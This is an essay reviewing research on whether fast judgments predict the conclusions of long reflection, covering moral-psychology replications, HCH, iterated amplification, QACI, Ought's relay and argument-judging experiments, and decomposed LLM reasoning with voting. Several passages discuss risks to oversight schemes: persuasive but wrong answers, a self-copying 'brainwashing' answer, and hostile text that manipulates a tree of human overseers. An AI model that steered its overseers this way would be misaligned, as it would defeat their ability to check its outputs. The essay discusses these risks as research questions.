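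A team at Masaryk University in Brno repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students, having registered its plan in advance. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování* ("Reflection and reasoning in moral decision-making"), report these average ratings, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
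|---|---|---|---|
| Rated at once | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Rated after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

Two minutes of thought made no difference to how much the stronger argument helped (partial eta squared for the interaction was below 0.001). The team had aimed for 352 participants, which would have given it a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original, so chance is not a very likely explanation for the null result. In a second replication, with 717 students, the stronger argument did slightly better overall, but the extra time again made no difference. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which reports both replications, concludes that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on who takes part and in what setting.

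Unlike the Harvard volunteers, the Czech students answered on their phones after lectures. They also condemned Mark and Julie much more strongly. In the first replication, 226 of the 347 students chose one of the two lowest ratings. Herec and colleagues suggest that their students were less liberal, and that people with firm views are harder to persuade. That may be right, but ratings this low left plenty of room for the strong argument to raise them.

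Each student gave a single rating, so the experiment compares different people and can't show whether anyone changed her mind. If two minutes made half the students harsher and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the experiment would have produced the same averages.

### The wider evidence on moral judgment

Greene's theory of moral thinking concerns dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to stop a train that would otherwise kill five. It predicts that a quick emotional reaction makes people refuse, and that deliberation makes them more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Experimenters have tested this by setting time limits, giving people a second task at the same time, tiring them out first, or prompting them to rely on intuition or on reasoning.

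Rehren (2024) combined 68 results from 14,003 participants in a meta-analysis of this work, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant for the "personal" dilemmas alone, which many researchers consider the best test of the theory. So a forecaster who hears someone's snap judgment about the train dilemma has no good reason to expect that more thought will make that person more or less willing to push.

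In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small, and in every group most people kept their first choice. This quick first choice predicted the final one very well, and much better than the reasons did. But participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably, so their first choice may have lasted partly because it affected how they judged the arguments against it.

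Training in moral argument doesn't obviously help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that the order of a set of dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other academics'. The effect was just as large among participants who had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This is a real example of a bias that measuring drift would miss, like that of the panel that saw only one photograph.

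### What people do with the extra time

Most of these experiments treat thinking time as a measure of deliberation, but a person can spend two minutes going over a story again, looking for reasons to keep her view, or thinking about something unrelated. Herec and colleagues suspect that the students in their study stayed with their first reactions, and recommend asking people in future studies to justify their answers.

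In three experiments, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*) found that people who thought about reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm, than people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. This was true regardless of how long they took. Thinking about reasons had no reproducible effect on how much they cared about consequences, although on Greene's theory reflection should make people focus more on consequences. So what someone would conclude after an hour's thought may depend on whether she spends the hour examining her reasons or her intuitions.

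Another possibility is that hurried people reason the same way as unhurried people but make more mistakes. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (2025), Prystawski and Goodman taught 162 participants how each neighbouring pair of lights was connected in a chain of five coloured lights. The two lights in each pair were either always in the same state or always in opposite states. Participants then had to work out the state of one light from that of any other, which could take up to four steps. Half had five seconds per question and half had no time limit.

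Prystawski and Goodman had expected hurried people to manage the one-step questions and be reduced to guessing on the rest. Instead, accuracy fell by a similar amount at every distance. This fits a model in which people go through all the steps but have some probability p of making a mistake at each. Since two mistakes cancel out, the probability of a correct answer after n steps is

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2p)ⁿ

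Suppose p is 10% without time pressure and 30% with it. Time pressure then lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on one-step questions and from about 70% to 51% on four-step questions. The drops are nearly equal, but a hurried answer to a one-step question is still informative, while a hurried answer to a four-step question is little better than a coin toss.

If moral reasoning works like this, quick judgments should predict conclusions close to a person's starting views fairly well, but tell us almost nothing about conclusions that take many steps to reach. The comparison is imperfect, because nothing about the lights makes one answer tempting. Someone who loses track of an argument about Mark and Julie will probably fall back on her disgust instead of answering at random, in which case her mistakes won't cancel out.

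### How soon people stop

When people can think for as long as they like, they often decide sooner than they expect to. In the first of seven studies in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018), one group predicted that they would need to see about 16 of 40 paintings in an unfamiliar style to know whether they liked the style. Another group, who looked at the paintings one by one, made up their minds after 3.5. They knew they would have to look at all 40 anyway, so deciding early wouldn't let them leave sooner.

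The same thing happened when people judged character and ability. Participants learned facts one at a time, such as how a neighbour treated others or what grades a student got. They expected to need 5.25 bad results in a row to reach a negative verdict, but needed only 3.46. For positive verdicts, they expected to need 5.50 good results and needed 3.35.

One of the studies lasted five days, though it tested a trivial judgment. Participants tried an email service called The Daily Cute, which sent them a funny cat video and a quotation every morning. After the first day, 22% had made up their minds about it. The rest expected to need 3.4 days on average and took 3.0. Participants also predicted their verdicts well, with 92% expecting to like the service and 89% liking it. But Klein and O'Brien had told them, truthfully, that the remaining days would be just like the first. Someone starting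 to think about captive animals has no such assurance, because the next month might bring a kind of argument she has never met.

People also tend to assume that the information they have is enough to understand a situation. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, found this when they gave some of their 1,261 participants all the information about a hypothetical situation and others about half of it. If so, a person's feeling that she has thought long enough is weak evidence that more thought would leave her view unchanged, and researchers can't get slow judgments just by allowing more time. Participants in the pilot, for example, left most of their time unused.

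### Two readings of an answer that stays the same

Suppose someone condemns the cages after thirty seconds and still condemns them after eight minutes. She might give the same answer after a century of thought, or she might change her mind because of considerations that take longer than eight minutes to find. Stopping early is harmless in the first case and may be disastrous in the second, but her answers over eight minutes don't show which case she is in.

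A rough calculation shows that a short experiment can barely distinguish final answers from answers that would change after much longer thought. Suppose there is a consideration that would change the mind of anyone who thought of it, and that finding it takes 100 hours of thought on average. A person who thinks for two minutes has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it. In a group of 165, the number of Czech students who waited two minutes in the first replication, there is a 95% chance that nobody finds it. If the first answers were all final, the chance that nobody changes would be 100%. Seeing no changes would therefore raise the odds that the answers were final by a factor of only 100/95. If each person thought for 40 hours instead, about a third would find the consideration, and the researcher would almost certainly see answers change.

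Politifact offers a better test because its questions already have much slower answers. Evans and colleagues point out that a fact-checker's ruling can count as an especially slow judgment by an expert. In the pilot, people had mostly stopped changing their minds by the final period, when only 5% of answers changed sides, yet their slowest answers agreed with the fact-checkers just 65% of the time. With the earlier payoffs of +1 and −5, acting on these answers would lose an average of 1.10 each time.

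This is the strongest evidence here against treating a stable answer as final, though not conclusive. Fact-checkers have skills the participants lacked, so the participants might not have reached the same rulings given a week. Evans also notes that some of the rulings are wrong.

No fact-checker can settle whether it is wrong to cage animals, but researchers could share the results of long thought with people who haven't had time for it. They might pay one group to study animal captivity for several months, then show people who had thought for ten minutes the considerations that changed the group members' minds. If many of those people changed their minds too, their answers had stayed the same earlier because they lacked time. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret. Their first answers might have been right, or they might have judged the new considerations by the answers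 they already had, as Stanley and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

Giving a quick answer may make people reluctant to change it. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, everyone gave a fast judgment and then revised it, which could be one reason the fast and slow judgments were so alike. To measure this effect, researchers could ask some participants only for a slow judgment and compare their answers with the revised judgments of the others. They would also need a group that answered twice without extra reflection, since people sometimes change their answers for no particular reason.

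## How do amplification and HCH assemble long reflection from short pieces?

If three thousand people think for two minutes each, they spend 100 hours in total, but each starts from the beginning and gets through only the first few steps of an argument. Amplification is meant to make short sessions build on each other by letting a reasoner delegate sub-questions to copies or models of itself. HCH is the result when every copy can delegate too.

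*Humans Consulting HCH* defines HCH using a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. When Hugh types in a question, the machine returns the answer that Hugh would give if he faced that question and had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who may consult further copies before replying. Each copy knows only what Hugh knew at the start, the question he is given, and the answers to any questions he asks.

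Christiano called HCH his best way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH is more definite than coherent extrapolated volition because it needs only a person, a time limit and a rule about what the messages may contain.

In an earlier essay, *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano explains why the result might deserve the name. He imagines spending a few days on a question with his usual tools and an oracle that tells him his own considered judgment on any other question. If O is the oracle, and R(O) stands for the answers he would give with its help, then the oracle is accurate when

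O = R(O)

Another round of the same kind of thinking would change nothing, so Christiano describes this as a reflective equilibrium.

### One question, two levels down

Suppose Hugh has 15 minutes to decide whether people may keep chimpanzees in cages for medical research. He might send off these questions:

- What does long captivity do to a chimpanzee?
- Which treatments would patients lose without the research?
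- Does an animal's interest in freedom count separately from its interest in not suffering?

The copy who receives the third question splits it again. He asks why freedom matters to humans even when losing it doesn't hurt, and whether chimpanzees have the capacity that explains this. One copy replies that freedom matters because people make plans and choose their company. Another replies that chimpanzees choose their company but probably don't plan far ahead. The copy who asked combines these answers and tells Hugh that a chimpanzee's interest in freedom counts separately, but less than a human's would. Hugh weighs this against what he has heard about captivity and medicine, and concludes that the cages are acceptable only for research likely to save many lives.

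Hugh made a moral judgment when he weighed the three answers, and so did the copy in the middle when he decided that a chimpanzee's freedom counts for less. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a similar example, in which the task is to compare two designs for a public transport system. Even after the sub-questions are answered, someone must decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. In a large tree, people make judgments like these at every level, and the person at the top sees only the results.

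### How much thought fits in a tree

If everyone asks 10 sub-questions, and there are five levels below Hugh, the number of sessions is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

At 15 minutes each, the sessions in the tree add up to about 27,800 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work. Two more levels would bring the total to about 1,400 years. But the longest chain of delegation in the smaller tree is only six sessions, or 90 minutes of thought.

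The short chain is less of a limit than it seems, because Hugh can ask his questions in order and put the answer to one into the next. Christiano and colleagues use this trick to work out the effect of repeating a shuffle. To find where a card ends up after 62 identical shuffles, one copy finds its position after 31, and another starts from there and does 31 more:

σ⁶²(x) = σ³¹(σ³¹(x))

Here σ(x) is where one shuffle sends the card in position x. If everyone in the tree works this way, each of the 100,000 people at the bottom starts where the previous one stopped.

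The relay is limited by how much each person can pass on. At 250 words a minute, a person can read at most 3,750 words in a 15-minute session. If she has to write ten questions and read ten answers, she has 90 seconds for each pair. Someone who had spent 14 years on the question would have far more than 3,750 words' worth of material in her head.

A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a ten-level tree of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, which comes to about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass on pointers, meaning references to material that they needn't read themselves. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Researchers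 have since extended the definition of HCH, and *Epistemology of HCH* notes that the original is now called weak HCH and the extended version strong HCH.

### Training a model to replace the copies

Since nobody can copy Hugh, iterated amplification uses a model, X, in place of the copies. Hugh answers a question with help from X, and the researchers train X to give the same answer by itself. The improved X then helps Hugh with the next questions. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from the easy questions that Hugh answers unaided. Once X can answer those, Hugh can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to answer those too. If all goes well, X comes to approximate a huge team of Hughs, using only the compute needed to run one model. To save Hugh's time, a second model learns how he splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work.

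Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program played Hugh, with the method for splitting every question already built in. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

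Unlike a direct forecast of a thousand-year reflection, this method lets researchers check each step. They can give the same question to X and to Hugh with his current assistants, then compare the answers. *Humans Consulting HCH* points out that nobody could give a model this sort of feedback on its predictions of the full, ideal HCH. But these checks show only whether X answers as the assisted Hugh would, not whether enlarging the tree brings its answers closer to what Hugh would conclude after long reflection.

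Christiano also describes more general versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a learning algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting the algorithm. In the third, a person consults the prices in a prediction market whose traders bet on what she will say. None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm or traders it relies on.

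### QACI: the same week again and again

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual intervals, replaces the tree with a chain. A person receives a file of, say, random digits, works for a week, and saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what she would have saved if the file had contained something else, such as the question about chimpanzees. Her answer can then become the file for another imagined run of the same week:

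a₁ = f(question), a₂ = f(a₁), a₃ = f(a₂), …

Here f(x) is what she would have written if she had received x. About 52,000 links would add up to a thousand years of work. Leake and Persson give a mathematical version in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists work that treats QACI as a way to implement the long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition.

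The real week is over by the time the AI acts, so the AI can't influence her to get a more convenient answer. But it needs a reliable way to locate the file in a mathematical description of the world and work out what would have followed if the file's contents had been different.

Every link begins with the same person in the same state. She may read in her notes that she has changed her mind 400 times, but she hasn't experienced any of those changes. This protects her from the gradual loss of sanity that Christiano's emulated human could suffer, but it also prevents her from maturing.

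### The case that a large tree is enough

Christiano's optimism depends on people being competent enough to use their copies well. A four-year-old with unlimited copies of herself would still play chess badly, but an adult could in principle play perfectly by asking whether each possible move wins and having copies examine every reply. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days per question are past a similar threshold of competence for questions in general, because they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" He doubts that a few seconds would be enough, and nobody knows whether 15 minutes would be.

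Christiano and colleagues also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members have careers to protect and conflicting aims. Copies of X have neither problem, and they can work one after another on a task that is hard to do in parallel. The tree doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove something close to the general claim for language models, which can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called their context. They show that any problem a computer can solve can be split into recursive calls, each of which may need exponentially less context than one continuous run. For example, to find what a simulated computer has in a memory cell at step 1,000, a call can make further calls to find what a few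 cells held at step 999, and those calls can do the same for step 998. Each call must track little more than the original problem, the step and the cell.

The system may need as many levels of recursion as there are steps, and it may repeat the same work many times unless it stores earlier answers. Yang and colleagues show that recursion with a fixed number of levels can do no more than a single reasoner who periodically summarises her work and throws the rest away.

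This result implies that if a computer could in principle reproduce 14 years of Hugh's thinking, a deep enough tree could too. But the people in that tree might only be operating a simulation of Hugh, one memory cell at a time. The proof doesn't show that they could divide the question into parts they understand. Christiano and his co-authors say their key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. They leave a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work. The research organisation Ought later tested similar ideas with human participants.

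### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, is about people who run a process they don't understand. He imagines workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop existing when the day ends. Together they must invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that nobody can properly explain to someone who doesn't know calculus. Yudkowsky calls this system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" because he can't see how the workers would do it except by following rules blindly, like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who produces Chinese sentences without understanding them.

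The workers' good intentions would then have no effect on the outcome, because none of them could tell whether the system was using the invention for good or evil. HCH has a similar problem with moral questions. If no copy of Hugh understands the argument that leads to the final answer, his values may have little influence on it, even though his copies did all the work.

Christiano replied that he didn't assume a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He argued that misaligned behaviour comes from particular pressures to optimise, and he aimed to combine the parts without introducing those pressures. He agreed that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without realising it. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks.

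He also conceded that amplification works no better than letting the person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do "nice things", but wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

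Neither of them proved his case, but the calculus example identifies a specific weakness. Some ideas take longer to learn than any session lasts. Pointers let a worker pass such an idea on, but he can't judge whether the next person is using it well.

### Insights that need one mind

People sometimes solve a problem suddenly after thinking about it for months. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, where Christiano offered a prize for evidence that his approach was doomed, a commenter asked how amplification could reproduce such insights. People can't observe the mental process that produces them, so they don't know how to split it into short pieces.

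Christiano answered that if an AI can learn to be creative by trial and error, amplification can too. His template was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching a small part of the possible moves, training a network to imitate the results, and using the network to search further. He thought the hard part was doing such a search without introducing harmful optimisation.

AlphaZero can test its moves against the rules of the game, which determine who has won. When a tree of people searches for a moral insight, the only test is the judgment of people who each have a few minutes. Christiano himself warns that an exhaustive search may find an answer that is "very persuasive without being accurate", and this danger grows as the tree searches more possibilities.

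A change of character is even harder to divide up. After ten years of looking after chimpanzees, Hugh might see confinement as an injury in itself. A copy could describe those years to him in a paragraph, but he would not have lived through them. The ten years could also make Hugh sentimental instead of wise. Counting only the changes he can justify to his earlier self would rule out some mistakes, but also much of what people hope to gain from long reflection. X might do better than the tree in one respect, since it can learn to treat a problem as a whole, but its training still rewards it for giving the tree's answer.

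### Answers that keep themselves going

The equation O = R(O) can have more than one solution. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, answering "yes" to everything is consistent, and so is answering "no" to everything. cousin_it raised the more disturbing possibility of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every Hugh would then correctly predict every other Hugh. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't rule this out if chains of questions can go on forever, and said he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right solution.

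Another commenter suggested that Hugh could ask only questions simpler than his own and count how many times the original question has been divided. In a tree with five levels, the people at the bottom have to answer unaided, so the process determines the result, apart from chance. A persuasive wrong answer could still appear at the bottom and spread upwards, but it would first have to arise from someone's own thinking or the material they were given. Christiano thinks a fully self-copying answer is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and can examine their reasoning in great detail.

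Giving each person only a small part of a text might protect them from manipulation. A comment that won $3,000 of Christiano's prize argues that the whole system would still be vulnerable, because a hostile text could work like a computer program that people run piece by piece. It also credits William Saunders with the point that people who see less may find it harder to notice that something is wrong.

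### Errors that add up

Suppose each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any wrong sub-answer spoils the answer above it. The people at the bottom are wrong 1% of the time, those one level up about 10%, and those two levels up about 67%. Hugh, at the top of a five-level tree, would almost certainly be wrong.

The usual remedy is to give every sub-question to several people and take a majority vote. If three people answer each question and their mistakes are independent, Hugh's chance of being wrong falls to about 2%, but the tree needs 25 million sessions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that this can work well for language models. Its system divides a task into the smallest possible steps, takes votes, and discards responses whose form suggests a mistake.

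However, copies of the same reasoner are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave language models a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must change places, along with the strategy for solving it. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini never solved this version when it handled each move separately. Voting raised its success rate to 16%, and having it also look eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed raised the rate to 56%. The model needed some ability to see beyond the current move to catch the errors.

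Different models tended to fail at different moves, so a mixed group might do better. A mixed group of people might also correct some of Hugh's moral blind spots, but its conclusion would no longer be Hugh's considered judgment.

### Which conclusions survive the trip up the tree?

A fact that takes years to discover can be stated in seconds. If chimpanzees are still distressed ten years after being released from their cages, a single sentence can report this and reach Hugh intact. The tree should also be good at checking whether his views about chimpanzees fit his views about infants, or at going through every medical alternative. In these respects, it would correct a short discussion's bias towards considerations that come to mind quickly.

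Amplification would help much less with considerations that take a long time to explain. At every level, each person has only 90 seconds to write a question and absorb the answer, which favors conclusions with simple arguments over those that depend on fifty small observations. For example, "it causes suffering" would pass through five levels unchanged, while a subtle account of what an animal loses by never choosing where to go might become "some loss of freedom" by the third.

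The tree's result also depends heavily on how Hugh first divides the question. If none of his ten questions leads to the interests of future patients, 27,800 hours of work may pass without anyone considering them. A person working alone for 14 years could discard her original questions after the first month. Hugh can reduce the risk by first asking which questions he should ask, a query that would start more than 11,000 sessions. But he would still have to choose among the suggestions in a few minutes, with the values and habits he started with.

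### Amplification in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now use recursion to help language models handle long texts. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that keep a text outside their context and call themselves on parts of it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5-mini with recursion outperformed the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult long-text tests, at a lower cost per query.

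Adding another level doesn't always help. In a reproduction of the method, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a second level of calls often lowered accuracy. When the task was to find information hidden in a text, some calls returned memorized constants from physics and mathematics instead of searching the text. Better training might fix this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a deeper tree gives wiser answers.

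The training loop is also in use. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announces four open models trained with what the company calls iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to reproduce the results of its own longer reasoning. The company aims to make the models more capable, not to work out a particular person's considered values.

Safety researchers now treat amplification as one of several ways to help people supervise AI, alongside AI critics and debates between AIs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that these methods all "bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results so far as "promising but mixed". For example, an AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

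*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system closer to the moral tree. The system divides a complex task into small decisions, asks the user to choose or rank options for each, and applies those preferences to the rest of the task. This makes it practical for non-experts, who don't need to understand the whole task. But someone who used it to decide about the chimpanzees could state a preference on every small point without ever considering whether she accepts the conclusion those preferences lead to.

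## What happened when reasoning was actually split into short pieces?

Between September and November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, then handed over to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

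In total, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. This result looks worse than it is because the average was only 72 minutes per puzzle, so many relays probably stopped before a single person would have finished. Ought warned that this wasn't a rigorous comparison with solo work, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. Ought added in its progress report at the time that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to the division of labour.

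Handing work from one player to the next still took a lot of time. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task that could be done without understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The longest relay passed through 41 people and took almost seven hours. One line of its code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. A programmer who had spent all day with the code might well have found it, but each player had only ten minutes to understand the code and look for errors.

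Ought also tried a tree structure, in which people split a question into sub-questions and saw only one at a time. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per turn. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer to limit how much each person could read and write instead, for example to 400 characters. Ought said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and expected people to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

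### Judging an argument one step at a time

The relay tested both dividing a problem and solving it. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), experts did the dividing and the participants only judged the pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step.

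Each judge looked at a single step, without seeing the review, and estimated how likely the claim was, given the quotations or assuming that the subclaims were true. A claim passed only if all its steps did. Ought analysed 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. For comparison, some judges saw the claim with no argument, and others saw it with quotations but no subclaims.

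| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of passing claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so 69% accuracy is a modest improvement.

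The result also depends on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and their estimates often differed widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine them. For the depth-2 figures, it used the estimate of almost the most sceptical judge and passed a step if that estimate was above 23%. Using the 25th percentile of the estimates with a 50% threshold instead lowers precision to 0.60. Using the median with a 75% threshold also gives a precision of 0.60, and lowers recall to 0.25.

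With the earlier payoffs of +1 for a true claim and −5 for a false one, acting on the claims that passed would gain an average of 0.45 per claim under the fitted settings but lose an average of 1.40 at a precision of 0.60. The gain is based on only 11 passing claims, ten of them true. If one more false claim had passed, the gain would have been zero.

Ought's experiment didn't establish that a deeper tree is better. Ought couldn't tell whether depths 1 and 2 really differed, and some depth-2 judges saw more text. Its employees wrote the arguments and picked claims that suited small trees.

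### A quotation that the rest of the text cancels

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the full review contains several clues to this, including that one activist is a college graduate. But the clues are scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert could quote only about 200.

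Ought found many false claims that look more than 60% likely from the quotation alone but less than 10% likely from the whole review. This is a small, clear case of overweighting as predictable drift, because reading further moves the estimate more than 50 percentage points away from the conclusion the quotation favoured. The result shows that an opponent and several judges may not be enough to prevent this. It doesn't measure how often this happens by accident, because the experts were looking for quotations that would make false claims plausible.

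Judges also missed gaps in the evidence. In another tree, the subclaims said that a reviewer had emphasised a film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges accepted that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world, but the reviewer was glad about its artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, and the opposing expert couldn't point out this gap by quoting the review. Of nine false claims that passed under one of the settings, eight did so partly because judges overlooked missing evidence.

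The method had the opposite problem with true claims whose evidence was spread out. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations may not convey that the film is avant-garde. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a related problem in which a claim follows logically from its premises but still misleads, because readers infer more than the premises support. Splitting a text into statements may therefore change what a reader takes from it, even if each statement remains true.

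### When language models do the small steps

EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, ran an early test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on nested arithmetic expressions such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)). Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15.4% to 66.4% on the least nested expressions and from 1.6% to 17.2% on the most nested. Padding the problem with blank spaces, which gave the model more computation but no written steps, didn't help.

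GPT-3 wrote all those steps in one answer, so it had access to its earlier work. In a version that turned sub-questions into separate queries, accuracy was 22% at the first level and 0.9% at the third. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored about 22%, hardly better than guessing.

By 2025 a small model could make more than a million separate steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the system gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model proposed one move. The system repeated the call until one move had been proposed three more times than any other.

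If each vote is right with probability p, the only rival is a single wrong answer, and the system waits for a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(all right) = [ 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ ]⁻ˢ

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct (p = 99%), requiring a lead of three votes would give this task a 34% chance of success, and requiring a lead of four would give it a 99% chance. But if p is only 40% on some step, requiring a larger lead reduces the chance that the right answer wins that step, from 23% with a lead of three to less than 2% with a lead of ten.

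The puzzle Pushkin and Abbé used, with two rows of pieces, had a few such steps, which is why voting helped so little there. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, they found that o4-mini's error rate was at most about 8% on every step.

### Whether the pieces fit the task

Many tasks don't divide as neatly as a puzzle with a known strategy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same. With a coordinator, a team did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate enquiries. At planning, where each move constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Errors multiplied by about 17 when agents worked independently, and by about 4 when a coordinator checked their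 work before combining it.

Fact-checking is closer to Ought's film reviews. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims and tested how well a language model could tell true rumours from false ones. They measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

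| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Subclaims, matching evidence and correct verdicts on them | 0.63 |
| Subclaims, matching evidence and a model's own verdicts | 0.60 |
| Subclaims and matching evidence, but no verdicts | 0.55 |
| Subclaims, all the evidence repeated each time and a model's own verdicts | 0.43 |

Splitting the rumours helped most when people had already found the right evidence for each piece and judged the piece correctly. On another dataset, where the model had subclaims but neither matching evidence nor verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. Akhter and colleagues also found that a checker could limit the damage by marking subclaims "unverified" when it couldn't judge them. One program did this for 35% of subclaims. It was clearly worse than the language model at judging subclaims, but its verdicts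 were almost as useful as the model's when the evidence matched.

Mathematical analysis also suggests that splitting helps only up to a point. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a hard question as a choice among many answers, which a model can break into a series of smaller choices. Splitting does harm if each step has too few options. Otherwise, there is a best number of steps, and adding more can't reduce the error.

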